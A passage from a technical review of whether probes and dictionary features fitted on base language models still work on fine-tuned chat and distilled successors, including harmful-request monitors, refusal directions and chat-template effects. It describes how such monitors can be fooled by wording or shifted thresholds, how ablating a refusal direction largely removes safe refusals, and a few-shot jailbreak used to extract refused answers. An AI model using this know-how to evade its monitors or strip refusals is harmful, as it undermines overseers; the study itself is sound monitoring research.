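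The dictionary trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B, a small Google model, did not transfer to the chat version. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two sets of weights. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also reports a marked loss of quality for this model and much better transfer for Mistral-7B, but suggests that some individual features may transfer even when the dictionary as a whole does badly. Researchers still reuse dictionaries in practice. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes a dictionary of about 2.1 million features, trained on the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and applies it to conversations with post-trained versions.

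A dictionary can do worse on a chat model because the weights have changed or because chat text differs from the text the dictionary was trained on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text on the base model increased the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model then added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed very little loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

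Some activations changed even though reconstruction was good. On identical web text, the cosine similarity between base and chat activations was below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens. For those tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each dictionary activates 100 features per token, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. Some turnover is unavoidable because a slight change in activations can swap features near the cut-off, and these tokens had changed the most. Still, the same dictionary can describe both models well while many of its individual features respond to different inputs, and a probe is more like one feature than the whole dictionary.

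### New features, or old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly alters when existing features fire. They tested this on refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. From the base model's dictionary, they took the 64 features that responded most strongly in the chat model to harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. They combined these features to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction. When they chose the 64 features by their responses in the base model instead, the similarity was 0.34. The two sets shared only five features.

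The first combination also worked for steering. Removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the real refusal direction had about the same effect. Removing the second combination left about 70% of responses safe.

This is good evidence that existing features are involved in refusal, but a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the difference between the two sets of features may also be due to prompt format, because base models have no chat template. The base activations came from a newline in a plain-text prompt, and the chat activations came from the end of the template.

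In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are new in the chat model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models together. It computes one set of feature strengths for each input but gives every feature two directions, one per model. If a feature's direction has almost zero length in the base model, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model. They showed that the standard training method often makes features look chat-specific when they are not. The method penalises the length of every direction, so it can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. It can also represent a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and a different combination of features for the base model.

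To check whether seemingly new features already existed in the base model, researchers measured how well each one could explain the base model's activations when scaled to fit. By this test, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from a standard crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B were not genuinely chat-only. A different training rule, which keeps only the most active features in each batch and has no length penalty, produced mostly genuine chat-only features. These included features for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the tokens of the chat template.

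Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result and compared the predictions with the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, the other half closed 6%, and all features together closed 78%. Over whole responses, all features together closed only 59%. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of that gap, so much of what chat training changed has no identified feature yet.

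The two teams' results conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Both studied Gemma 2 2B at nearby layers. Suppose a feature in the base model is inactive on harmful prompts but fires on them after fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues would count this as drift, while a crosscoder could show it as a chat-specific feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. The distinction matters little for a frozen probe, because either change can alter its scores.

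The case for reuse is strongest for skills that fine-tuning was not meant to change. Arithmetic training was not aimed at how Llama tracks objects in boxes, and Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task. Probes for harmful requests detect something closer to what safety training targets. Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that the internal mechanism of refusal depends on the post-training method and that some methods produce a distinct one. Given this finding and the results for Gemma v1 and BERT, reuse is a reasonable default, but a developer cannot assume it will work for a particular model and property.

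### Why a small average change can still break a probe

Even where reuse is well supported, the measures behind it average over things that a probe does not.

| Measure | What it averages over | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refit-probe accuracy | Prompts, with new weights for each model | Any movement that a new probe can follow |
| Circuit accuracy | Prompts for one task | Changes that leave the answer the same |
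| Loss recovered | Tokens of general text | Errors on rare inputs, or in directions that barely affect the next token |
| Unexplained variance | Tokens and all coordinates | Movement along a few directions |
| Change in a feature's mean activation | Examples | Rises on some inputs that cancel falls on others |

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines drift as a feature's mean activation after training minus its mean before. If harmful and benign prompts are equally common, and a feature rises by 1 on every harmful prompt and falls by 1 on every benign one, its drift is zero, even though a probe along that feature would separate the two classes better than before. If the changes were reversed, the drift would still be zero, but the probe would separate the classes worse.

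More generally, when activations have many dimensions, an update can barely change them overall but still shift a probe's scores substantially. Suppose activations have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probe's weight vector *w* has length 1, so its scores have a standard deviation of 1. If an update moves every activation by one unit along *w*, the squared movement is 1, or 0.02% of the total variance of 4,096, and the cosine between a typical activation before and after is about 0.9999. But every score rises by one standard deviation, which is enough to raise a 1% false-positive rate to about 9%.

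An average squared movement of 2% of the variance would still count as small. It would shift a score by about 0.14 standard deviations if it were spread evenly over all directions, but by about nine if it were all along *w*. Even the cosines of 0.9998 or higher that Tsatsos found for models trained only with RL would allow a shift of more than one standard deviation in this example.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on a mathematical reasoning dataset and found that the change at layer 25 was concentrated in a small subset of features. A probe with little weight on those features would be barely affected, while one that relied on them could change a great deal. The average change over all features would not distinguish the two cases. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a more informative design for this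 purpose because it extracts the main directions in which activations moved, which a developer could compare directly with *w*.

Probes can also keep working when fine-tuning changes activations a lot. In the distilled models that Tsatsos studied, activations had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's on the same prompts, much further from 1 than in the models trained with RL. The frozen probes still ranked harmful and harmless prompts almost as well as before, so most of the change was either orthogonal to *w* or shifted both classes' scores by similar amounts.

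## Base-model probes tested on released instruct and distilled models

Developers often publish a base model together with models trained from it, so a researcher can fit a probe on the base model and test the frozen probe on the others without doing any fine-tuning. In such tests, probes for truth and for harmful requests have transferred well, and probes for answers that a model refuses to give have transferred partially. These results prove less if the probes mainly responded to the wording of prompts, because such probes should keep working after almost any update.

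### Truth probes on Llama and Mistral

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested probes on simple statements such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India." Their six datasets covered cities, Spanish vocabulary, inventors' home countries, classes of animals, chemical symbols and scientific facts. Their probe was a difference-in-means direction between true and false statements, computed at the last input token in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of Mistral-7B. They tested it on each dataset using a direction computed from the other five.

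They then applied the base models' directions, unchanged, to three fine-tuned models: Meta's instruct version of Llama, an SFT version of Llama from the Tulu 3 project, and Mistral's instruct model. The table gives the accuracy of these frozen probes in per cent. The number in brackets is the difference, in percentage points, between that accuracy and the accuracy of a probe computed from the fine-tuned model itself. A positive number means the frozen probe was more accurate.

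| Test dataset | Llama SFT | Llama instruct | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 85.3 (+0.82) | 95.9 (+1.26) | 95.8 (−0.08) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98.9 (+0.43) | 98.9 (+3.76) | 88.8 (+4.72) |
| Inventors | 93.1 (+1.16) | 92.2 (+3.45) | 90.2 (+2.30) |
| Animal classes | 95.6 (−0.37) | 96.5 (−2.29) | 98.9 (−0.16) |
| Chemical symbols | 97.0 (+2.15) | 95.1 (−1.05) | 84.2 (+4.32) |
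| Scientific facts | 77.7 (+0.14) | 80.9 (−1.61) | 76.3 (+0.18) |

The frozen probe beat the successor's own probe in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Subtracting means does not maximise accuracy, and both probes had to generalise to a new subject, so the successor's own probe does not set an upper limit on accuracy here. The datasets are also small. The largest shortfall, 2.29 points on animal classes, is about four of 164 statements.

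The frozen probe's accuracy never fell more than 1.6 points below its accuracy on the base model. On cities it rose from 81.1% on base Llama to 95.9% on the instruct model. Du and colleagues' formula has no offset, so the threshold is a projection of zero, and a large shift of all activations along the direction should have lowered accuracy. The result is therefore some evidence that both the ranking and the threshold transferred, unless they first centred each model's activations on their own mean, which would have hidden such a shift.

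Two details make the results in the table harder to interpret. Du and colleagues dropped an SFT version of Mistral because it did no better than guessing on these datasets, so we don't know whether the base probe would have failed on that model for a separate reason. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about whether they put four worked examples before each statement when computing the direction.

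The same team found that truth directions from the base models also worked for steering the fine-tuned models, but refusal directions mostly did not. Successful transfer for one concept therefore doesn't reliably predict transfer for another, even between the same two models.

### Harmful-request probes on eight successors

Tsatsos tested harmfulness probes on four base models, each with two successors: the developer's instruct model and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from the same base. The training prompts came from XSTest, which was designed to expose models that refuse too readily and contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, asking how to kill a Python process (a running program) is safe, but asking how to kill a person is not.

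The prompts fall into ten safe types and eight unsafe ones. Tsatsos combined each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, which gave eight groups, then tested on each group in turn after training on the other seven. This prevented a probe from relying on a contrast it had seen in training, such as the one between harmless and harmful uses of "kill". Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt.

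For each successor model, the table gives the AUCs of the frozen probe and a refit probe, averaged over the eight groups, and the angle between the old and new difference-in-means directions.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: frozen / refit | Angle | Instruct: frozen / refit | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24.2° |
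| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos rightly describes this as similar observed accuracy, not proof of equivalence. The 95% interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model extends to an AUC loss of 0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because any two of the eight test rounds share six of their seven training groups.

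The frozen probe had a lower AUC than a refit probe on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors separate the two classes slightly better than their base models do, which roughly offset this loss. An auditor who checked only whether the frozen probe's AUC had stayed level would therefore miss the loss.

Averages over the eight groups can also hide a large drop in one group. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for each family instead of choosing the layer again each time, the Llama probe's average AUC fell by 0.019 on the distilled model (the paper's text wrongly gives 0.013 as the largest drop for any distilled model). Most of that came from questions about historical events, where AUC fell by 0.125, and questions about privacy, where it fell by 0.062. The historical group has only 50 prompts, so its result is noisy, but a user who cared about such questions would want to check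 it.

XSTest prompts share a style, so Tsatsos also trained probes on all 450 and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse requests unnecessarily. The test set had 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. On the base models, the AUCs were lower than on XSTest, ranging from 0.669 to 0.840. The AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on the instruct models in all four families.

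Despite those gains, the frozen probe scored about 0.06 lower than a refit probe on the Llama and Qwen2.5-14B instruct models. On the Qwen2.5-Math instruct model, the refit probe scored 0.03 lower than the frozen one, which can happen because both probes were trained only on XSTest. Reusing the old probe was reasonable in all eight cases, but refitting would have helped noticeably in two.

### Why the angle was a poor guide

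Rotations of up to 35° do less damage than one might expect. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer of every network tested, so the choice of layer does not explain it.

To test whether updates move the harmfulness direction specifically, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five used every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three used labels for whether a prompt opened with "How", had a capital letter on any later word, or was longer than the median. Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction slightly more than all 35 split directions in three model families and slightly less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with differences of about 0.01 in cosine. The length direction rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. Distillation evidently rotates many directions by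 similar amounts, so a rotation of this size doesn't show that it affects harmfulness specifically.

Tsatsos sees no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC. Across the eight successors in the table, the correlation between the angle and the change from the base model's AUC is about −0.78, so larger rotations tended to go with smaller gains. But this change combines the probe's loss with the successor's own improvement, and most of the instruct models, which rotated less, also became easier to separate. The shortfall from the refit probe is the more relevant measure, and its correlation with the angle is only about 0.15, so the angle had almost no predictive value here. Eight successors of four base models are too few to settle whether the angle predicts the probe's loss.

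The frozen probes also lost less than the angles suggest. By the cosine rule, they should have kept 82% to 86% of the class separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probes' weights. On the instruct models, the probes kept more than the rule predicts in two families and less in the other two. Tsatsos presents the pattern for distilled models as exploratory because it rests on four averages.

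Running a probe on a few hundred labelled prompts is more informative for deciding whether to keep it than computing an angle. It takes little more work, because computing the angle also requires labelled prompts.

### Answers that an instruct model declines to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes to predict the answer a model would give to a question it normally refuses, rather than a property of the prompt such as harmfulness. The answers were numbers, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the percentage of a politician's statements that are lies. Many of these questions have no reliable answer, but the study was concerned only with what the model would reply.

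Their base models were Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and 01.AI's Yi-6B. For each country, occupation, political figure or invented person, they gave the model a neutral sentence saying that a document describes it, and recorded the activations at the last token. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the base model's answers from those activations. They applied the frozen regression to the instruct model's activations and correlated the predictions with the instruct model's answers, which they obtained using jailbreaks, prompts that get around a refusal. One jailbreak showed the model five made-up questions with numerical answers before the real question.

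For many attributes, the base model's probe predicted the instruct model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the instruct model. Transfer worked best for countries and also worked for many attributes of occupations. It was much less reliable for political figures and invented people, but in many of those cases a probe trained on the instruct model also did badly. Shrivastava and Holtzman say only that probes "sometimes" transfer. They conclude that instruction tuning keeps the model from expressing some information without removing or relocating that information.

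This experiment is a harder test than the previous ones in one respect, because the labels come from the old model and the target answers come from the new one. The probe can succeed only if both the encoding and the answers persist. When transfer fails, the direction may have moved, or the instruct model may give different answers about how honest lawyers are.

The test is easier in other respects. Correlation ignores constant errors and changes of scale, so a probe could put every IQ 30 points too high and still get a perfect result. More seriously, Shrivastava and Holtzman treat the instruct model's answers as the held-out data, which implies that the same countries and occupations appeared in training and testing. With only 222 countries and several thousand activations for each, a regression can partly memorise which activations belong to which country. If the instruct model's activations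 for France stay close to the base model's, the regression will return nearly the same answer for France even if it never found a general direction for IQ. Holding out some countries from both steps would have distinguished memorisation from a general direction.

### Probes that read the wording

Memorised countries are a special case of a broader problem. In all these tests, the old and new models read the same text. A probe that responds to particular words or phrases will transfer as long as the new model still represents them in roughly the same way, and a language model can hardly stop representing them. At the extreme, a classifier that counts words and ignores the model gives identical scores before and after any update, so its AUC does not change. Successful transfer alone is therefore no evidence that the model kept its representation of harmfulness.

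In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 instruct models to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the same datasets. But simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the activation classifiers may also have relied on wording rather than on whether a prompt was malicious.

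The team then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probe still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. Its accuracy was only 21% on the altered prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, but rose to 96% when GPT-4o also rephrased them. The probe had evidently relied on how people phrase malicious requests. Safe XSTest prompts with alarming vocabulary produced false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

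Wang and colleagues also compared base models with instruct models, but they trained a new probe on each model instead of transferring one. All the probes did well on familiar data and badly on AdvBench, where accuracy was 33% to 47% on the base models and 34% to 43% on the instruct models. These results show how a transfer test could mislead, since a probe can have the same flaw before and after an update and therefore look stable.

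Low accuracy on AdvBench may make some of their failures look more severe than they are. AdvBench contains only malicious prompts, so accuracy on it is the detection rate at a fixed threshold, which can be low even if the probe scores every AdvBench prompt above every benign one. Wang and colleagues' altered prompts are stronger evidence of failure, because rephrasing alone changed the probe's decision while the content stayed harmless.

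Tsatsos addressed this problem by training text-only classifiers on the same prompts as the probes. The best one used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. A classifier using single-word counts reached 0.679, and one using prompt length reached 0.508, close to chance. The base-model probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the best text classifier in every group and every family. The frozen probes scored at least 0.872 on the successor models, so they kept most of their advantage over the text classifier after the update.

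On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the base-model probes beat it by a less consistent margin: 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.03 for Llama. The probes also flagged many benign requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos therefore concludes that they respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

The text classifier is a weak baseline in one respect. It learned from only 450 prompts, whereas a probe reads activations from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. The probe can therefore use the similarity between "murder" and "kill" even if only one of them appeared in its training set, which the text classifier cannot do. A probe could beat this baseline by handling vocabulary better, even if it captures little about what a request would lead to.

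The truth probes are less exposed to this objection. "The city of Kozhikode is in India" and "The city of Kozhikode is in the United States" follow the same template, and neither country's name is true or false in itself. Word counts therefore give a classifier little information, particularly when it is trained on other subjects. A truth probe might still respond to how familiar a combination is, since Kozhikode and India appear together in far more texts than Kozhikode and the United States. But detecting familiarity requires knowledge that only the model can supply, so a probe that still works after fine-tuning is evidence about the model's internals and not only about the prompt.

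### A less favourable result for privacy requests

Das and Fioretto, in *NeuroFilter* (2026), built probes to stop AI agents from complying with requests that violate someone's privacy. A probe from the base model Qwen2.5-7B reportedly lost accuracy in most layers of the instruct version. This conflicts with what Tsatsos found for other models in the same family, though several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

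Tsatsos's main results use only layers that had worked well on the base model, but this does not explain much of why the losses were small. When Tsatsos tried a difference-in-means probe at every layer of every network, the largest loss of AUC was 0.030.

The choice of measure could matter more, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not. In the earlier example with class means two standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of 84%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, accuracy drops to 74% while the AUC stays the same. A loss of accuracy at most layers is therefore compatible with Tsatsos's results if the privacy scores shifted but kept their order.

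Probes for privacy violations may also be harder to transfer. Das and Fioretto found that the directions for these violations depend on context and are not universal, which makes sense because the same medical detail is appropriate to share with a doctor but not with an employer. Individual words are therefore less useful to the probe, which removes the most dependable reason for transfer. The probe has to rely on how the model combines a piece of information with a recipient, and instruction tuning could well change that.

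A general loss of readable information in the Qwen2.5-7B instruct model is unlikely to be the cause. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether this model will solve a maths problem correctly. On the MATH dataset, they scored 0.84 on the instruct model and 0.77 on the base model. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, they scored 0.78 and 0.67. The comparison is loose because the labels describe each model's own success, and it does not test a frozen probe. Still, it suggests that instruction tuning can leave this model's activations easier to read for some purposes. Comparing the AUC of frozen and refit privacy probes at the same layers would show whether the old direction had failed, the threshold had drifted, or the property had become harder to decode.

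### What a released pair cannot attribute

Comparing an instruct model with its base model measures only the net effect of all the training stages between them, which often used data that the developer has not published. If SFT lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 and preference tuning then raised it by 0.06, an auditor would see a gain of 0.01 and neither of the larger changes. The gain of 0.027 for Qwen2.5-14B could have come from any training stage after the base model.

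The distilled models make it easier to isolate a cause because DeepSeek trained them with SFT alone. In every family, distillation rotated the harmfulness direction further than the developer's own instruction tuning did, by as much as 14° for Qwen2.5-14B. But the distilled and instruct models also differ in the subjects of their training data, the length of the answers, the amount of training and who trained them, and any of these could explain the additional rotation.

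Du and colleagues tested two models trained separately from the same Llama base, the Tulu SFT model and Meta's instruct model. On Spanish vocabulary, the frozen truth probe beat the refit probe by 0.43 points in one model and by 3.76 in the other. Because Meta did not train its instruct model from the Tulu model, this difference cannot be attributed to what Meta did after its own SFT stage.

The transfer tests also cover a narrow range of models. The instruct and distilled models come from five base families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), the largest has 32 billion parameters, and none was released after January 2025. All four distilled models were made with the same recipe. Developers now train reasoning and agent models with much longer reinforcement learning, which could move activations further or in different ways.

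Tsatsos gave the instruct models raw prompts so that they would receive the same tokens as the base models. This keeps differences in input from affecting the comparison of weights, but a deployed instruct model normally receives each message inside its chat template, so the last eight tokens are likely to include template text.

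## Prompt format and token position as a source of error

Moving a probe from a base model to a deployed instruct model changes the input as well as the weights, because the raw text is replaced by a chat template, often with default system text. If the probe then does worse, the cause may be the format rather than the training. This matters because a developer can choose which tokens to apply the probe to and what text to fit it on, but usually has to accept the new weights.

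### One request in two formats

A base model receives only the words of the safe XSTest request "How can I kill a Python process?" The template for Meta's Llama-3 instruct models, which Arditi and colleagues reproduce, adds text around the request. The table describes that text and marks where a probe could read.

| Part of the input | Raw text | Llama-3 template | Possible reading positions |
|---|---|---|---|
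| Opening | Nothing | A marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header, a blank line | Rarely used |
| Request | How can I kill a Python process? | The same words | Last token of the request (the question mark), or the average over the request |
| Closing | Nothing | A marker that ends the turn, a header containing "assistant", a blank line | Last template token (the blank line) |
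| Answer | Whatever the model writes next | The model's reply | Tokens of the answer |

Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, the template text after the request cannot affect the request's activations, but the template text before it and any system text can affect all of them. Averaging over only the request's tokens excludes the template tokens' activations but does not remove the influence of the earlier text.

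The last template token comes after the whole request, and the model predicts the first word of its answer at that position. The activation there may therefore reflect the coming answer as much as the request. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the closing tokens because they wanted to understand how the model formulates its response.

A fixed window, such as the last eight tokens that Tsatsos averaged, can also mix request tokens with template tokens. In the Llama-3 template, it would cover the last three tokens of the request and the template's five closing tokens. Because the probe is linear, its score on an average equals the average of its scores on the separate tokens. If it scores the three request tokens at 2.0 and the five template tokens at −1.0, the window's score is (3 × 2.0 − 5 × 1.0)/8 = 0.125. If the template tokens scored −1.0 in every prompt, differences between prompts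 in the average request-token score would shrink to three eighths of their size, and the old threshold would be wrong. In practice, the template tokens also pick up information from the request, so their scores vary.

### What the main studies chose

| Study | Input to the old model | Input to the new model | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Raw text | Raw text | Average of the last eight tokens |
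| Shire and Kim, first set of updates | Raw text | Raw text | Average of all tokens |
| Shire and Kim, second set | Chat template, except for one base model | Chat template | Average over the user's message, with the last template token as a check |
| Duan | Chat template | Chat template | Last template token |
| Arditi and colleagues, refusal direction | Chat template | No update | One token of the closing, chosen separately for each model |

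Giving both models raw text is the cleanest way to test the weights, but raw text is unusual input for the instruct model. Arditi and colleagues note that some chat models behave poorly without their template. Using the chat template for both models creates a similar problem, because a base model may have seen few or no template markers in pretraining. A base-to-instruct comparison therefore always takes at least one of the models outside its normal input.

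The choice of position may also explain why two studies got different results. After LoRA updates, Duan's probes lost a median of 0.037 in AUC, while Shire and Kim's lost only about 0.009. Shire and Kim say they cannot separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training, but the studies also differed in token position. Shire and Kim's probes averaged over raw text, while Duan's used a single template token.

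### The OLMo-2 step from base model to SFT

Shire and Kim's comparison of the OLMo-2 base model with its SFT successor is the clearest case of the weights and the prompt format changing together. The base model read raw text, while the successor read prompts in its chat template. After the update, the frozen probe at its 1% threshold flagged 5.9 times as many benign prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 10.4 times as many safe XSTest prompts. It also flagged 96% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, up from 46%. Its AUC on WildGuardMix rose by 0.003, so the scores had moved up but still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before.

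Shire and Kim say that they cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of weights here. The size of the increase does not show which one caused it, because a change of weights can evidently produce a large increase without a template. When they moved a probe from the Mistral-7B base model to its instruct version and gave both models raw text, flags on safe XSTest prompts rose 13.5-fold. In the other four base-to-instruct pairs they tested on XSTest with raw text, the increase ranged from 1.25-fold to 6.2-fold.

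A better comparison stays within OLMo-2. In their first set of updates, Shire and Kim gave raw text to both the OLMo-2 base model and the final instruct model, and false positives rose 3.1-fold. The instruct model comes after the SFT step, but the two training stages in between each raised the false-positive rate by only about 5%. The larger difference is that the raw-text test used another safety dataset, Aegis 2.0, instead of WildGuardMix. In the two updates that Shire and Kim ran on both datasets, false positives rose less on WildGuardMix (9.5-fold against 17.4-fold for Mistral, and 2.1-fold against 2.4-fold for Llama-3). If OLMo-2 follows the same pattern, the weights alone would explain a rise of up to about threefold on WildGuardMix, and the template would account for the remaining factor of about two. This split is a rough estimate based on two other models, and nobody has measured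 it.

### Reading the same update at another token

For every update in the second set, Shire and Kim also fitted a probe at the last template token. The table compares the two positions for six of the nine updates. A ratio of 2 means the false-positive rate doubled at the frozen threshold.

| Update | Change in input format | False-positive ratio: message average | False-positive ratio: last token | AUC change: message average | AUC change: last token |
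|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base to SFT | Raw text to template | 5.87 | 0.53 | +0.0029 | −0.0478 |
| Llama-3 to 3.1 instruct | Default system text added | 2.25 | 0.50 | −0.0006 | −0.0033 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 instruct | Default system text changed | 1.03 | 0.24 | −0.0040 | −0.0194 |
| Mistral instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | None | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.0043 | −0.0123 |
| Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 mini | None | 1.17 | 0.79 | −0.0010 | −0.0011 |
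| OLMo-2 SFT to DPO | None | 1.05 | 1.15 | +0.0004 | −0.0005 |

Shire and Kim sort updates by whether the false-positive rate at least doubles, at least halves, or does neither. Moving the probe to the last token changes the category for all three updates that introduced a new input format and for none of the six that didn't. This suggests that the format contributes to the changes in false-positive rate, though three updates is a small sample.

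The layer and regularisation strength were chosen again for the last-token probes, so position was not always the only difference. For Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, however, both choices were the same each time, so the reading position alone determines whether a deployer sees twice as many false alarms or half as many.

The OLMo-2 base model has no template, so its last-token probe presumably learned from the final token of the raw request. On the SFT model, the last token was the blank line after the word "assistant". Given how different those tokens are, an AUC loss of less than 0.05 is surprisingly small. The share of safe XSTest prompts that the probe flagged did not change, with a ratio of 1.00 compared with 10.4 when averaging over the message. This may only mean that it flagged almost none of them before or after, because Shire and Kim count any share below one in 250 as one in 250.

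### Signals in the template and in the answer

Arditi and colleagues searched every closing token of the chat template for the vector that best controlled refusal. In nine of their 13 chat models, the best vector came from the last token. In Yi 6B and both Llama-3 models it came from the fifth token from the end, which marks the end of the user's turn, and in Gemma 2B from the second to last. Yi 6B and Yi 34B use the same template but had different best positions, so a developer cannot infer the best position from the template alone. The search chose vectors for how well they steered the model, so the best token for a probe may differ.

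Leong, Yin and colleagues claim more broadly, in the title of a 2025 paper cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), that the safety mechanisms of aligned models "tend to be anchored in the template region". Minder and colleagues' crosscoder results are consistent with this, since many of their chat-specific features fired mainly on template tokens. If safety training does mainly affect the template region, a probe that reads the request should be less affected by later changes in that training. It would also miss part of what the instruct model computes about safety, and a base-model probe fitted on raw text could never have learned that part.

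Duan also tested probes that read the answer instead of the prompt. Across 12 combinations of model, monitor and update, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the answer and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Duan concludes that the losses in the main benchmark are not an artefact of reading a prompt token, which is reasonable because AUC also fell for probes on the answer.

It is less clear that probes generally work worse on answers. Duan's paper does not specify which answer tokens the probes used, or whether the old and new models processed the same answers. If each model wrote its own, the text changed along with the weights, which is the same problem as with templates. When a model has learned to refuse politely, the probe is applied to different words, even if the model's internal representation of those words is unchanged. Running one stored set of answers through both models would remove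 this difference. But a deployed monitor has to work on whatever the new model writes, so a developer would want to measure the probe on both the stored answers and each model's own.

### Separating format from weights

Running the same prompts through the old and fine-tuned models in both formats, with the same frozen probe and comparable token positions, separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format. The table gives invented mean scores on benign prompts, in standard deviations, for a probe fitted on the old model with raw text.

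| | Raw text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| New weights | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, and the threshold is 2.33. The false-positive rate is 1% for the old model on raw text and 20% for the new model in its template. The new weights alone would raise the rate to 2.7%, and the template alone would raise it to 2.1%. These two changes correspond to shifts in the mean score that add up to 0.7, but the total shift is 1.5. The remaining 0.8 is an interaction: the template shifts the mean score more with the new weights than with the old.

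With an interaction this large, how much of the change is attributed to the weights depends on the prompt format. The new weights shift the score by 0.4 on raw text and by 1.2 in the template. A researcher who tests only on raw text would report 0.4, but the total change in deployment is 1.5.

Prompt format and fine-tuning are likely to interact, because instruction tuning changes how a model responds to the template. Arditi and colleagues have evidence of a similar interaction, though they measured behaviour instead of probe scores. They edited the weights of several chat models to remove the refusal direction, then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's does not,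 but giving Llama-2's prompt to Qwen 7B only lowered its rate to 75.5%. The same prompt therefore had a large effect on Llama-2 and a small effect on Qwen, although these are unrelated models and not two versions of one.

None of the frozen-probe studies tests the weights from before and after a single update on both raw text and templated prompts. Tsatsos tests both sets of weights on raw text, and Duan tests both in the template. Shire and Kim come closest. Their two OLMo-2 experiments cover the base model on raw text, a successor on raw text and a successor in the template, but they use different datasets and different successors. Neither experiment runs the base model in the SFT model's template.

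The design would be easier to complete for Shire and Kim's Llama-3 and Qwen2 updates, because both versions are instruct models trained with a chat template and only the system text differs. Running Llama-3.1 without its default system block, and Llama-3 with it, would show how much of the doubling in false positives comes from that block. This would require two more passes over their existing benign prompts and no new labels.

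## Concept directions followed through pretraining

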